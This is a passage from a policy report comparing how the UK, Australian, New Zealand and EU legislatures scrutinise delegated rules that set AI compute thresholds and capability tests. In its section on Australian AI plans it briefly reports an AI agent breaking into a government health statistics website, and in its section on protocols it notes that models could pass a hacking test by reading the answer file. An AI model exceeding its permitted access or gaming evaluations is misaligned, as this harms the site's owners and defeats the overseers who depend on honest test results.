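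Annulment stops further action under an instrument, but under the 1946 Act anything already done remains valid and the minister may make a new instrument. For example, if the Commons annulled a compute threshold on the 39th day, after a regulator had relied on it to order a developer to run tests, the order would still have been lawful when the regulator made it. The minister could sign an instrument with a slightly different threshold the next day.

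*Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* (Fowler, 2023) describes two negative instruments that the Commons did not debate before time ran out in early March 2023, although MPs had tabled motions against both. One concerned controls on trade between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, and the other stopped a Scottish gender recognition bill from becoming law. The Lords, where the government has less control over the timetable, debated the trade instrument for almost two hours. MPs did hold an emergency debate on the decision to block the Scottish bill, but it dealt with the policy and gave them no formal opportunity to examine the text of the order.

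Between December 2019 and mid-March 2023, MPs tabled motions against 28 negative instruments, and the Commons debated 11 of them. The Leader of the Opposition had signed the motions against 10 of those 11. Fowler found that the number of other signatures made little difference to whether a debate took place. A backbencher with good evidence against an AI threshold would therefore need the opposition leader to take an interest, or a peer to raise the matter in the Lords.

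### The affirmative and super-affirmative procedures

Under the draft affirmative procedure, the minister cannot sign the instrument until Parliament has approved it. Both Houses must normally approve it, although some financial instruments need approval only from the Commons. The Hansard Society says this usually takes four to six weeks.

In the Commons, a Delegated Legislation Committee normally debates the draft. It has 16 to 18 members, usually not experts, whom the party whips in effect choose for that instrument or a group of instruments. They debate a motion that they have "considered" the draft. The instrument goes forward even if they vote against this motion, according to Procedure Browser's *Motion to consider the instrument tabled (House of Commons)*, a page of Parliament's procedural database. The whole House then votes on another day without debate. The committee may sit for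 90 minutes, but Hansard Society's *Evidence to the House of Commons Modernisation Committee* (2025) puts the average debate at 30 minutes. Eight committees in early 2024 finished in under ten minutes.

Peers debate the draft in the chamber or in a Grand Committee before the chamber formally approves it. A peer who objects can table a "fatal" motion to stop the draft, or merely a motion of regret, like the one on the Online Safety Act thresholds. In one way the Lords has more power over instruments than over bills, because the Commons cannot override its refusal to approve them.

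The super-affirmative procedure adds a period for comments before Parliament votes. Ministers can propose it, for example, for legislative reform orders, which reduce burdens imposed by existing laws. As UK Parliament's *Minister recommended the instrument follow the super-affirmative procedure* describes, both Houses have 60 days to consider the proposed order and recommend changes. The minister must have regard to their comments but may then lay the order unchanged. Members still cannot amend the text, but they can ask for a different figure before the vote, which would be a real advantage for an AI threshold. The procedure is little used for legislative reform orders. UK Parliament's *Super-affirmative pre-approval period ends* lists one that completed the 60 days, a 2018 order on the horserace betting levy. Other Acts have their own versions, and the Hansard Society counts at least nine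 forms of strengthened scrutiny.

### The work of the three committees

The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee mainly examines the powers in a bill and the procedures attached to them, before any instrument is made under those powers. If an AI bill applied the negative procedure to instruments setting thresholds, the committee could recommend the affirmative procedure instead.

The committee has sometimes accepted very broad powers over new technology. The Hansard Society's *Framework legislation and Henry VIII powers* (2025) describes a 2018 bill on electric vehicles, one part of which consisted entirely of powers to make regulations about charging points. Ministers argued that charging technology was so new that nobody could tell what rules it would need. The committee accepted this, but wanted the bill to define more tightly who had to obey the regulations. The Hansard Society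 also names AI as a field where such bills may occasionally be necessary. The 2018 case suggests that the committee might accept a delegated test for AI but ask for a firmer definition of the developers covered.

The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, with members from both Houses, meets weekly to check the legality and drafting of instruments. It asks whether the minister has exceeded the delegated power, used it in an unexpected way or drafted the instrument unclearly. It does not consider whether the policy is good. Peers usually cannot vote on an affirmative instrument until the committee has reported. The Study of Parliament Group's *Evidence on delegated legislation* (1996) noted that the committee's work had no direct effect on an instrument's progress in the Commons.

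The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, a Lords committee with no Commons equivalent, considers policy. It can draw an instrument to the House's attention if, for example, the explanation is inadequate or the instrument achieves its aim imperfectly. Outsiders can also send it their objections. In the Northern Ireland trade case it received over 40 pages of submissions, which no Commons committee was in a position to consider. But its warnings are not binding. In April 2026 the Lords approved draft regulations, moved by Lord Hanson, to which the committee had drawn special attention (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

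### Lowering a compute threshold

Suppose Parliament has enacted the illustrative clause on covered models, and the first regulations set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A year later, training has become about three times as efficient, so the minister lays a draft that lowers the threshold to 3 × 10^24. One MP agrees with the new figure but notices that the draft counts only pre-training compute, leaving out reinforcement learning.

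When the minister lays the draft, the MP can compare it with AISI's advice and the minister's reasons, both of which the clause requires him to publish. She can write to ask him to withdraw the draft and lay a corrected one, and she has a strong argument if AISI recommended counting reinforcement learning. This is probably her best chance of changing the text, but he can refuse.

The Joint Committee would check that 3 × 10^24 lies within the Act's limits and that the draft states how to measure compute. It would object if the draft gave no method. It would probably say nothing about reinforcement learning, because leaving it out is unwise but lawful.

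The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee could ask the department how many more developers the draft would cover and why the draft leaves out part of their training. The MP might learn more from the answers than from any debate, but the committee cannot rewrite the definition either.

She can then speak in the Delegated Legislation Committee even if she isn't a member, although she can't vote there. The minister might promise to look at the definition next time, which would put the promise on record without changing the draft. A few days later the whole House votes, and she must choose between a threshold with a loophole and no change.

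If an MP who wants stricter rules helps to defeat the draft, the old threshold of 10^25 remains, which has the same loophole as the draft and misses more models. If the old regulations are about to reach their two-year expiry, defeating the draft could leave no model covered. She therefore has good reason to vote for a draft she thinks is defective. The veto is more useful to a member who wants weaker regulation, because that member prefers the old threshold to the draft.

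A peer in the Lords could move a motion regretting the omission, but the draft would still go ahead unchanged once both Houses approved it.

One case suggests how long parliamentary approval would take. Some regulations under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 went before Parliament on 2 February 2026. Peers considered them in Grand Committee on 17 March and approved them two days later, according to Westminster Brief (2026). A 45-day process is tolerable for a threshold that changes once a year, but if the threshold were reviewed every couple of months, Parliament would barely have finished with one draft before the next arrived.

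### How often Parliament rejects an instrument

The Hansard Society counted 16 statutory instruments that Parliament rejected between 1950 and June 2022, 11 in the Commons and five in the Lords. Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, put the figure at 17 out of 170,000 in a 2016 lecture, according to Hodder Education Magazines' *The dangers of delegated legislation*. On either count, Parliament rejects about one instrument in 10,000.

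The two counts probably differ because of the tax credit regulations of 2015, which would have withdrawn £4 billion from about 3 million people. The Institute for Government identifies these regulations as the last affirmative instrument the Lords failed to approve. But the motion to reject them outright did not pass, as Lord Thomas of Gresford, a Liberal Democrat peer, recalled in Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill Debate* (2024), and peers voted for delay instead. The Lords last annulled a negative instrument, a set of rules for London elections, on 22 February 2000.

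The Commons last rejected an instrument on 24 October 1979, in a case about the price of paraffin. The House agreed to the opposition's motion without a formal vote, according to an official list in Hansard (2002), the record of parliamentary proceedings. The list has 17 Commons entries since 1945, including some documents that are not strictly statutory instruments, and its compilers warned that it might be incomplete. The government itself proposed the rejection in six of the 17 cases, four of which were orders on constituency boundaries in 1969. The official totals, though very low, therefore overstate how often MPs have defeated a minister who wanted an instrument passed.

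Peers still table fatal motions but rarely come close to winning them. On 4 February 2026 the Lords rejected a motion to block regulations under the Public Order Act 2023 by 295 votes to 62, according to Church in Parliament's page on bishops' voting, *Votes* (2026).

### What the low rejection rate means

Critics can reasonably conclude that Parliament's control is nominal. Ministers nearly always have a majority in the Commons, their whips help to choose the committee, and members must accept or reject the whole text. Peers have more freedom, but they are likely to use their veto over instruments sparingly because they are unelected and might lose it by using it. After the tax credits vote, the Prime Minister commissioned the *Strathclyde Review* (2015) to consider, among other things, whether the Lords should keep that veto.

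The low rate could also mean that scrutiny works before instruments reach a vote. Officials know that committees will read each instrument, so they may correct mistakes first. The Joint Committee offers to look at some drafts before ministers lay them. Departments also withdraw instruments. A UK Parliament (2026) timeline shows the government withdrawing one draft on 8 June, a week after the timeline began. In one week of the last Parliament, 35% of the instruments laid before both Houses contained errors, so departments had to withdraw them and start again.

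Defeats that leave an instrument in force may also have some influence, because a minister who loses a vote has to explain himself and may be more careful next time. According to a ministerial answer reproduced by UKPOL (2016), the government had suffered 35 defeats in the Lords on motions about delegated legislation since 1950, five of them in the 2015–16 session. Only a handful of these defeats stopped an instrument.

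Both explanations have some merit, and many instruments are too uncontroversial for anyone to oppose. But the evidence for influence behind the scenes is mostly about errors. A department has good reason to correct a figure outside the statutory limits, because a court could quash it, but a half-hour discussion among 17 MPs gives it much less reason to change a policy that the minister wants. The Online Safety Act thresholds went through both Houses unchanged despite well-informed criticism. Changes made before an instrument is laid leave little public trace, so nobody knows how many there are. For an AI threshold, the present system would probably catch bad drafting but leave the minister's chosen number unchanged.

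### Proposals for reform

In *Democracy Denied?*, the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee concentrated on preventing ministers from taking excessive powers. It wanted them to declare when a bill was a skeleton and fully justify making it one. In exceptional cases, the committee would get time to question a minister before the Lords held its main debate on the bill. It proposed tougher procedures for regulations made under skeleton powers, and said those made under Henry VIII powers should normally need an affirmative vote. It also asked the Cabinet Office to restore to its guidance the presumption that ministers would accept most, if not all, of the committee's recommendations.

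These changes would help members to question an AI bill, but would be less help to an MP who later disagreed with one definition in a threshold. The Hansard Society's *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023) addresses that problem more directly by having a joint committee sort all instruments by importance, whatever procedure the enabling Act specified. Ministers could make the uncontroversial ones immediately. Permanent Commons committees with specialist staff would examine the rest, and could question ministers and outside experts.

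MPs still could not amend the instrument itself, but they could amend the motion to approve it. The MP in the example could propose approving the new threshold on condition that the minister counted reinforcement learning. Peers could ask the Commons to think again before approving an instrument. Once the minister had made the instrument, any member would normally have 30 sitting days to seek its revocation. The specialist staff may matter as much as the new powers, since an MP must first notice that a definition leaves something out. In its 2025 evidence, the Society named AI as one of the fields where MPs need better support.

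Lord Thomas tried to put part of this into law with a private member's bill. Under the bill's text, as published by UK Parliament, the Lords could withhold approval of a draft and send its concerns to the Commons. MPs could reject the concerns or ask the minister to make changes. If they asked for changes, the minister would have 40 days to withdraw the draft, and could lay it again with or without amendments. Parliament could therefore make the minister reconsider a draft but could not require a different threshold.

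Baroness Neville-Rolfe, speaking for the Conservatives, objected in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 contributions to the Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill* (2024) that only peers could start this process, which would give the unelected House more power over regulations than the elected one. She also feared that a troublesome House of Lords could obstruct a government by repeatedly sending back instruments. The first objection is a good one, but Parliament could meet it by giving MPs the same right. The second is harder to answer for AI, where repeated delays could leave an obsolete threshold in force.

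The Lords passed the bill, which reached the Commons in July 2025 but went no further before the session ended. The government had already refused to support it. Baroness Anderson, the minister, told peers in June that the government was training civil servants and had introduced a "delegated powers toolkit" to improve instruments. She added that "we do not agree that further legislation is the way", according to Westminster Brief's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill* (2025). Better training may well reduce drafting errors, but it gives members no way to change a policy.

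Reform has also stalled in the Commons, which the Hansard Society blames on a lack of engagement from both front benches. Opposition leaders expect to be ministers one day, so they may not want to make instruments easier to block. In April 2026, however, the Lords Procedure and Privileges Committee recommended an extra Grand Committee of up to three hours on Tuesdays, for delegated legislation only. The Commons Procedure Committee had seven inquiries open that spring, none about delegated legislation, according to Beyond the Vote, a website that follows Parliament's work.

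## Disallowance in Australia and New Zealand

In Australia, Parliament usually considers a rule after it has become law. A minister or regulator makes the instrument, which can take effect at once, and either House can then cancel it through a process called disallowance. The *Legislation Act 2003* sets out the standard procedure, which applies to every "legislative instrument" unless another law exempts it.

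### How a House cancels an instrument

The government must first put the instrument on a public register, and then has six sitting days to table it, or lay it before each House. If the government misses the deadline, the instrument ceases to have effect, according to a procedural guide from the Parliament of Australia. A minister therefore can't keep an instrument in force by withholding it from Parliament.

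Once the government has tabled the instrument, any member of either House has 15 sitting days to give notice of a motion to disallow it. That House then has another 15 sitting days to deal with the motion. The instrument ends if the House votes for the motion and stands if it votes against. If the House has not voted by then and the member has not withdrawn the motion, the law treats the instrument as disallowed.

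The Senate cannot extend the first 15 days, according to the Parliament of Australia's guidance for senators, so a senator who finds a flaw on the sixteenth day is normally too late. But these are sitting days, and the Senate usually sits on only 50 to 60 days a year, so the two periods together can last half a year or more. A new AI threshold would bind developers throughout that time, even though it might still be disallowed.

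A motion can also target part of an instrument. Parliament of Australia's *Disallowance alert 2025* (2025) lists one by Monique Ryan, an independent MP, against a single item in a schedule to regulations on health and aged care. This would help the British MP imagined earlier, who agreed with a new compute threshold but not with its exclusion of reinforcement learning. An Australian MP with the same view could propose cancelling the exclusion and keeping the new threshold if the exclusion had its own paragraph, but would probably have to challenge both if they were in the same sentence. She still could not replace 3 × 10^24 with a figure she preferred.

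After a disallowance, the government may not make an instrument that is "the same in substance" for six months unless the House that disallowed the original agrees. The need for such a rule was clear by 1931, when the Scullin government kept remaking regulations on dock labour as soon as the Senate had disallowed them. In a 1943 case on wartime regulations, the High Court considered whether the new rule had substantially the same effect as the old one. If the Senate had just disallowed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that test would presumably bar a new threshold of 9.9 × 10^24. Whether it would bar 5 × 10^24 is less clear, and might depend on how many models lay between that figure and 10^25.

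### What happens when nobody votes

If the government never makes time to debate a motion against an instrument, the instrument survives under the British negative procedure but lapses under the Australian rule. In Fowler's count, MPs challenged 28 negative instruments, and the Commons did not debate 17 of them. In Australia, each of those 17 would have lapsed unless the member had withdrawn the motion.

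A government that expected this would have held the votes, and with a majority it would have won them. Under the Australian default, then, the government has to defend the instrument in the chamber and its supporters have to vote for it in public, but a minority cannot cancel whatever it dislikes. A backbencher with good evidence that an AI threshold was wrong could get a decision without the Leader of the Opposition's support.

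The composition of the Senate probably matters at least as much as the default. Governments nearly always control the House of Representatives but seldom the Senate, which voters elect by proportional representation. The last government with a Senate majority held it from July 2005 until it lost office at the end of 2007. Ministers therefore need votes from other parties and independents. Because senators are elected, they can use their veto with less hesitation than British peers. If Westminster adopted only the default, the Commons would hold more debates but would probably reject few more instruments.

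Disallowance by one chamber is a strong power, and the American constitution does not allow Congress to give it to either of its houses. But it is only a veto, so a senator who wants a lower threshold than the minister's cannot set one through disallowance. She can, however, threaten disallowance unless the minister promises to change the threshold.

### The Senate committee

Most of that bargaining is about legality and clarity, and a committee does it. The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation checks instruments against principles in the Senate's standing orders. It asks, for example, whether:

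- the enabling Act and the constitution permit the instrument;
- the people it affects had a proper chance to comment;
- the drafting and the explanation are clear;
- people can obtain any document the instrument relies on free of charge;
- it interferes too much with personal rights, or denies people an independent review of decisions;
- the matter belongs in an Act.

The committee does not normally ask whether the policy is wise. Like the British Joint Committee, it would object to a compute threshold with no method for counting compute. It might also say that a figure that determines who has any duties at all should be set in an Act, which the Joint Committee would not raise.

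If the committee needs more time than the 15 days allow, its chair gives a protective notice of motion, which preserves the power to disallow while the committee waits for the minister's answer. On 10 February 2025 the chair, Senator Deborah O'Neill, gave notice against a set of parking rules for federal land, proposing to move the motion 15 sitting days later. On 12 February she announced that she would withdraw it, and she did so the next day. A senator must announce a withdrawal in advance so that a colleague can take over the motion, even after the first 15 days have passed.

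Ministers and departments often satisfy the committee by promising a change. The Parliament of Australia's *Index of undertakings* records these promises and whether they have been kept. In July 2024, a department agreed to improve the explanation of a standard for agricultural chemicals, and it did so within a month. In March 2024, the Attorney-General promised to move permanent exemptions in the money-laundering rules into the Act and put time limits on the rest. The index lists this more substantial promise as outstanding. For AI, a minister could quickly promise a clearer explanation of a test, but keeping a promise to amend the Act would have to wait for a bill.

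The committee examines well over a thousand instruments a year, and in most years the Senate disallows a handful at most. Even one disallowance among 1,500 instruments, though, would be more than six times the British rate of about one in 10,000. The published undertakings are also better evidence of influence than anything available for Westminster.

### Exemptions and expiry

Neither house can disallow an exempt instrument. Some Acts exempt the instruments made under them, and the *Legislation (Exemptions and Other Matters) Regulation 2015* lists further classes. In 2020, 17.4% of delegated legislation was exempt from disallowance, according to *Accountability Mechanisms*, a paper on reform by the campaign group Accountability Round Table. The exempt instruments included emergency health measures under the Biosecurity Act. In June 2021 the Senate resolved that governments should claim exemptions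 only in exceptional circumstances, but a resolution cannot prevent Parliament from creating another exemption by Act.

A government could easily argue similarly that a rule against a dangerous AI model must not depend on a vote months later. That argument is plausible for an order that lasts a few weeks, but it is a poor reason to exempt a general threshold that the government will have spent months preparing.

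An Act can also let officials set a standard by "notifiable instrument". The government must publish such an instrument, but neither House can disallow it. Senator Dean Smith, who chairs the Senate committee that examines bills, listed this among the committee's concerns in a statement on an environment bill. Parliament's control over the tests under an AI Act could therefore depend on which type of instrument the Act specifies.

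Most legislative instruments also expire, on the first 1 April or 1 October after ten years on the register. This expiry, called sunsetting, clears out obsolete rules and makes departments review the others. Ten years is far too long for AI thresholds, so an AI Act would need its own, much shorter limit. If training efficiency improved threefold every year for a decade, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP to train at the start would take about 1.7 × 10^20 at the end, which is less than one A100 chip can do in a week at its rated speed.

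### Rules that refer to a changing protocol

Delegated legislation often adopts an outside document instead of repeating its contents, as aviation rules do with international standards. Under Australia's *Legislation Act 2003*, an instrument may adopt an Act or another disallowable instrument "as in force from time to time", so that later amendments apply automatically. It may adopt any other document only as it stood when the instrument took effect or at an earlier date, unless the enabling Act provides otherwise. This distinction makes sense because Parliament can control changes to its own Acts and to disallowable instruments, but not a private laboratory's changes to its own documents.

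Hickie (2017) describes delegation as a bargain in which the legislature hands over power in return for oversight. Codes, guidelines and protocols can upset that bargain if they supply the real content of a rule while the legislature sees only the instrument that mentions them. Hickie examines whether Australian states needed safeguards like those in the federal law.

Suppose an Australian regulation requires developers to test their models for hacking ability using version 3 of a research institute's protocol. Six months later, the institute finds that models can pass by reading the answer file, and it publishes version 4 with different scoring. Developers must still use version 3 until the minister makes a new instrument. The minister must also explain the instrument and table it, and either House may disallow it.

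The enabling Act could avoid the delay by allowing the regulation to adopt the protocol "as in force from time to time". Version 4 would then become law on the day the institute published it. But a change in scoring can change which models pass. METR's scoring choices changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from about 11 hours to more than 270, so a revision that looked technical could bring a group of models within the law. No minister would have approved the change, and neither House would have anything to disallow.

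The ordinary limit therefore seems right for the cut-off score and for any scoring rule that greatly affects the result, but it is too strict for software fixes and replacement questions, which testers may need every few weeks. An Act could let the institute make those changes on its own and require an instrument for the rest, although people would argue about which changes were minor.

The committee's principle of free access is hard to apply to capability tests. If a regulator publishes all the questions in a test, they will probably end up in training data, and a high score will then show little more than that the model was trained on the answers. A regulation could describe the method and keep the questions secret, but senators would then have to trust whoever held them or hear evidence about the questions in private.

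### New Zealand's Regulations Review Committee

New Zealand has only one chamber, so no second House can block a government that has a majority. Its safeguard is the Regulations Review Committee, which by convention has an opposition MP as chair. Anyone affected by a regulation may complain to it. Parliament's standing orders give it nine grounds for drawing a rule to the House's attention, which include:

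- a conflict with the aims of the enabling Act;
- an unusual or unexpected use of the power;
- undue interference with personal rights;
- failure to follow the consultation procedure;
- content that belongs in an Act.

Victoria University of Wellington's chapter *Regulations Review Committee* notes that these grounds are wider than those of a court, which can only decide whether a regulation is within its maker's powers. But the committee does not consider policy and can only recommend changes. A developer could complain that the government had ignored the developer's evidence about a test, but not that the cut-off score was too low.

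Unlike other MPs, the committee's members can also trigger the automatic cancellation of a rule by giving notice of a motion to disallow it. Under the *Legislation Act 2019*, the rule is cancelled after 21 sitting days unless the House has dealt with the motion, the member has withdrawn it or Parliament has ended. Kiwiblog's *The Regulations Review Committee* (2013) explained that, under the earlier version of this law, the government had to agree to a debate and a vote to save the rule.

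An automatic disallowance first happened in early 2013, more than 20 years after the law introduced the procedure. Charles Chauvel, an opposition MP, had given notice against parts of some regulations on road user charges, and the House let the deadline pass. No Right Turn (2013), a politics blog, called it "a minor constitutional milestone". It still appears to be the only case. The power may nevertheless influence regulations, since the same blog noted that many had changed after the committee reviewed them, but it is hard to know how much of this was due to the threat of disallowance.

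New Zealand's House can also amend a regulation by resolution or substitute another, which neither the British nor the Australian chambers can normally do. An MP who accepted a compute threshold in principle could therefore propose a different figure. The proposal would need a majority, so the government could still defeat it, but members would at least vote on the figure itself.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed that the committee could work quickly. *Parliamentary scrutiny of COVID-19 legislation*, a paper on New Zealand's experience, describes temporary rules that required the committee to examine every COVID-19 order and report within six sitting days or 16 working days. The House could not vote to approve an order until the committee had reported or run out of time. A similar timetable for AI thresholds would be much faster than the 45 days that one set of British data regulations took.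 But the committee could understand the COVID-19 orders without special training, and a new AI test might take it longer to grasp.

### Australian and New Zealand plans for frontier AI

Australia changed direction twice in about two years. In 2024 the government consulted on mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. By December 2025 it had dropped them in favour of existing laws, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported, and set up an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million but no statutory powers. On 15 July 2026 the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. The government expected to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027, according to *Australian AI regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Lander & Rogers. An Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department is designing the legislation.

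The early plans mostly covered data centres, copyright and the economy. Safety became more prominent after OpenAI admitted in September that one of its agents had broken into a government health statistics website on 18 June. On 10 November Albanese announced that a new regulator would enforce the standards on every frontier AI company that wanted to operate in Australia, according to the Associated Press report *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, published by Boston 25 News. Companies would have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly.

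The government described frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", which is too vague to determine whether a particular model is covered. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's analysis, noted that the announcement contained no draft bill or threshold, and that nobody yet knew whether the test would use compute, capability or revenue. Companies would have to "respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change", but the government has not said who will have the power to update them.

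A parliamentary Joint Select Committee on AI then published a final report with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) says the report called for evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies and for a standing parliamentary committee on AI. Such a committee could build the expertise to question a threshold on its merits, which the Senate's scrutiny committee avoids doing.

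Nobody appears to have publicly proposed making AI standards disallowable. The closest suggestion came from the Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies. In its submission on the earlier guardrails, AIIA (2024) said that delegated legislation could allow revisions to a list of high-risk uses. A proposal may not be necessary, because the standards will be disallowable under ordinary law if the new Act lets a minister or regulator set them by legislative instrument and does not exempt them. Senators who want that control should check whether the bill contains an exemption or provides for the standards to be made as notifiable instruments, since either would remove it.

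New Zealand has no comparable plan. Its July 2025 AI strategy relied on existing law, and no bill on frontier models seems to have followed.

### Losing a threshold overnight

The obvious objection to disallowance is that it can remove a safety rule in an afternoon. Parliament of Australia's *Disallowance Alert 2023* (2023) explains that a disallowed instrument "thereupon ceases to have effect". A developer might spend months preparing for a test that is then disallowed, and a competitor might release an untested model the next morning.

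Disallowance leaves a smaller gap when the disallowed instrument had replaced an older one, because Australian law then revives the older one. If the Senate disallowed a threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, the previous threshold of 10^25 would apply again. Models between the two thresholds would no longer be covered, but models above 10^25 would be. Disallowing the first threshold made under a new Act would leave no threshold in force, because there would be no earlier one to revive. The six-month bar on remaking the same instrument would make this gap worse if the minister believed the disallowed figure was the right one.

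In July 2014 the Australian government relaxed the duties of financial advisers by regulation, and in November the Senate disallowed the change. Advisers who had relied on the relaxed rules immediately had to follow the stricter rules in the Act. The financial regulator promised to enforce these leniently until the following July, and within a month the government made new regulations containing the parts that senators accepted. The disruption was manageable, largely because the Act contained its own rules that applied once the change was disallowed.

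An AI Act could do the same by stating a threshold that applies whenever no regulations are in force. That threshold would go out of date like any other, but it would still cover some of the models that worry legislators. New Zealand's *Legislation Act 2019* offers another remedy, since a House resolution disallowing a rule can set a later date for the rule to end. Three months' notice would give a minister time to set a better threshold while developers kept testing under the old one.

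A third option is to delay the start of each instrument until the disallowance period has ended. Firms would then never have to prepare for a rule that was in force but could still be disallowed, though each change could take half a year to start. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it would more than double in that time. A fallback in the Act and a delayed end date therefore seem better than a delayed start for a threshold meant to keep up with the technology.

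## The European Union's power to change its compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act is the main AI law in force with a numerical threshold that a body other than the legislature can change. A new threshold takes effect only after the time for objecting to it has passed. The threshold has been 10^25 FLOP since the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the power to change it appears never to have been used.

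The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces this part of the AI Act through its AI Office. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, pass the laws. They can let the Commission amend parts of a law by a delegated act, which either can block.

### What the threshold decides

The threshold helps determine which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Developers of these models must test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyber attacks. The Commission has been able to fine model developers since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

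A model falls under these duties if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them.

The presumption mainly affects whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case. Under *Article 52*, the developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception, but the model remains covered unless the developer persuades the Commission. Below the threshold, a developer that does not think its model is among the most advanced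 does not have to notify the Commission, which must find the model itself and justify a decision about it.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require this. The Commission therefore has a duty to act only when a change is necessary, and the article does not specify who decides that or by when.

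The article doesn't say whether the threshold should rise or fall. Gains in efficiency are a reason to lower it. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and those are now trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to raise it. Either change would arguably reflect the state of the art. The Commission would have to decide whether the law is meant to follow the leading models or the level of capability that worried legislators in 2024.

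The power is also narrower than the one in the illustrative British clause. The Commission can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks, but Article 51(3) does not clearly let it replace the compute presumption with one based on another measure, such as research spending. However, the Act sets no upper or lower limit on the threshold.

### How a new threshold would become law

Suppose the Commission adopts a delegated act on 1 February 2027 that raises the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. *Article 97*, as published by the European Commission, requires the Commission to consult experts chosen by each member state before adopting the act, though it need not follow their advice. Under a 2016 agreement between the institutions, Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as the national experts and can send their own experts to the meetings. A member of the European Parliament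 (MEP) who follows this work could therefore question the proposed threshold before the Commission adopts it.

The Commission must notify Parliament and the Council as soon as it adopts the act. They have three months to object, until 1 May in this example. Either can extend the period by another three months, to 1 August. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect without a vote. It can take effect sooner if both say they will not object.

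An MEP who prefers a threshold of 5 × 10^25 cannot amend the act and can only ask Parliament to reject it. Under the EU treaties, rejection needs the votes of a majority of all members, currently 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against rejection. The Council can reject the act only if at least 20 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, vote to do so. These majorities are harder to reach than the simple majority that can annul a British instrument.

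If either institution rejects the act, the threshold stays at 10^25. This avoids the gap that disallowance can leave in Australia. As at Westminster, the veto helps whoever prefers the existing threshold, so an MEP who wants stricter rules could use it to block an increase but not to obtain a reduction.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. Revocation would take effect the day after the decision was published, or on a later date set in the decision, but delegated acts already in force would remain valid. Revoking only the power under Article 51(3) would leave the threshold unchanged until the EU passed a new law. This would punish the Commission for misusing the power, but would not help if the Commission had failed to use it.

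The delegation lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five, unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before the period ends. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before the first five years end, by about the start of November 2028. The power could therefore continue indefinitely without either institution voting on it again.

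Parliament and the Council rarely object to delegated acts. In January 2016 Parliament rejected one on baby food by 393 votes to 305 because members thought it allowed too much sugar. In 2019 the Council unanimously rejected a Commission list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Parliament's best-known attempt of recent years failed in July 2022, when 278 members voted to block an act that classed some gas and nuclear investments as green and 328 voted against blocking it. Blocking the act required 353 votes.

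The baby food case is the most encouraging of these for AI. Members compared a numerical limit on sugar with the World Health Organization's advice and rejected the limit on its merits. But no comparable advice exists on how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

### Whether the threshold is an essential element

Article 290 of the EU's main treaty lets the legislature delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law. The law itself must settle the essential elements and state the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. The Court of Justice can annul a delegated act that goes beyond these limits, even if neither Parliament nor the Council objected.

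The court's leading explanation of "essential" comes from a 2012 case about patrols at sea. The Council had the power to supplement the EU's border code, and it used that power to make rules on intercepting ships and on what to do with the people rescued. Parliament sued and won. The court held that only the legislature may make political choices that require weighing conflicting interests, and it noted that the powers given to border guards could seriously affect people's fundamental rights. The Council's power predated Article 290, but lawyers still rely on the test.

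A threshold that determines who has to obey a law seems essential. This one determines which companies must pay for tests and risk being fined, and setting it requires weighing public safety against the burden on companies with harmless models. On this view, the legislature could delegate the method of counting FLOP but not the threshold.

Ordinary updates are probably non-essential, because Parliament and the Council made the main choices themselves. They decided to regulate the most capable models, defined high-impact capabilities, wrote the duties and set the first threshold. They also allowed changes to it only to keep up with the state of the art. Since the threshold creates only a presumption, moving it does not finally settle whether any model is covered. The preamble calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted over time, so members knew they were not fixing it permanently.

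This argument gets weaker as the change gets larger. Raising the threshold to 10^26 to follow the leading models looks like an update. But raising it to 10^29, above any model now known, would leave the Commission to identify systemic-risk models almost entirely by its own decisions, and a court could well regard that as a new policy. The Commission's reasons matter too. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an article for the regulatory news service MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. That is a legitimate political aim, but Article 51(3) doesn't give it as a reason for changing the threshold. No court appears to have ruled on these questions for the AI Act.

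### Other ways to change what the law covers

The Commission can change what developers must do without touching 10^25. Parliament has a veto over only some of these methods.

| Method | What it changes | Parliament's control |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act under Article 51(3) | The compute threshold, or added benchmarks | Can object or revoke the power |
| Delegated act amending Annex XIII | The criteria for designating models | Can object or revoke the power |
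| Designation of one model | That model's legal status | No veto |
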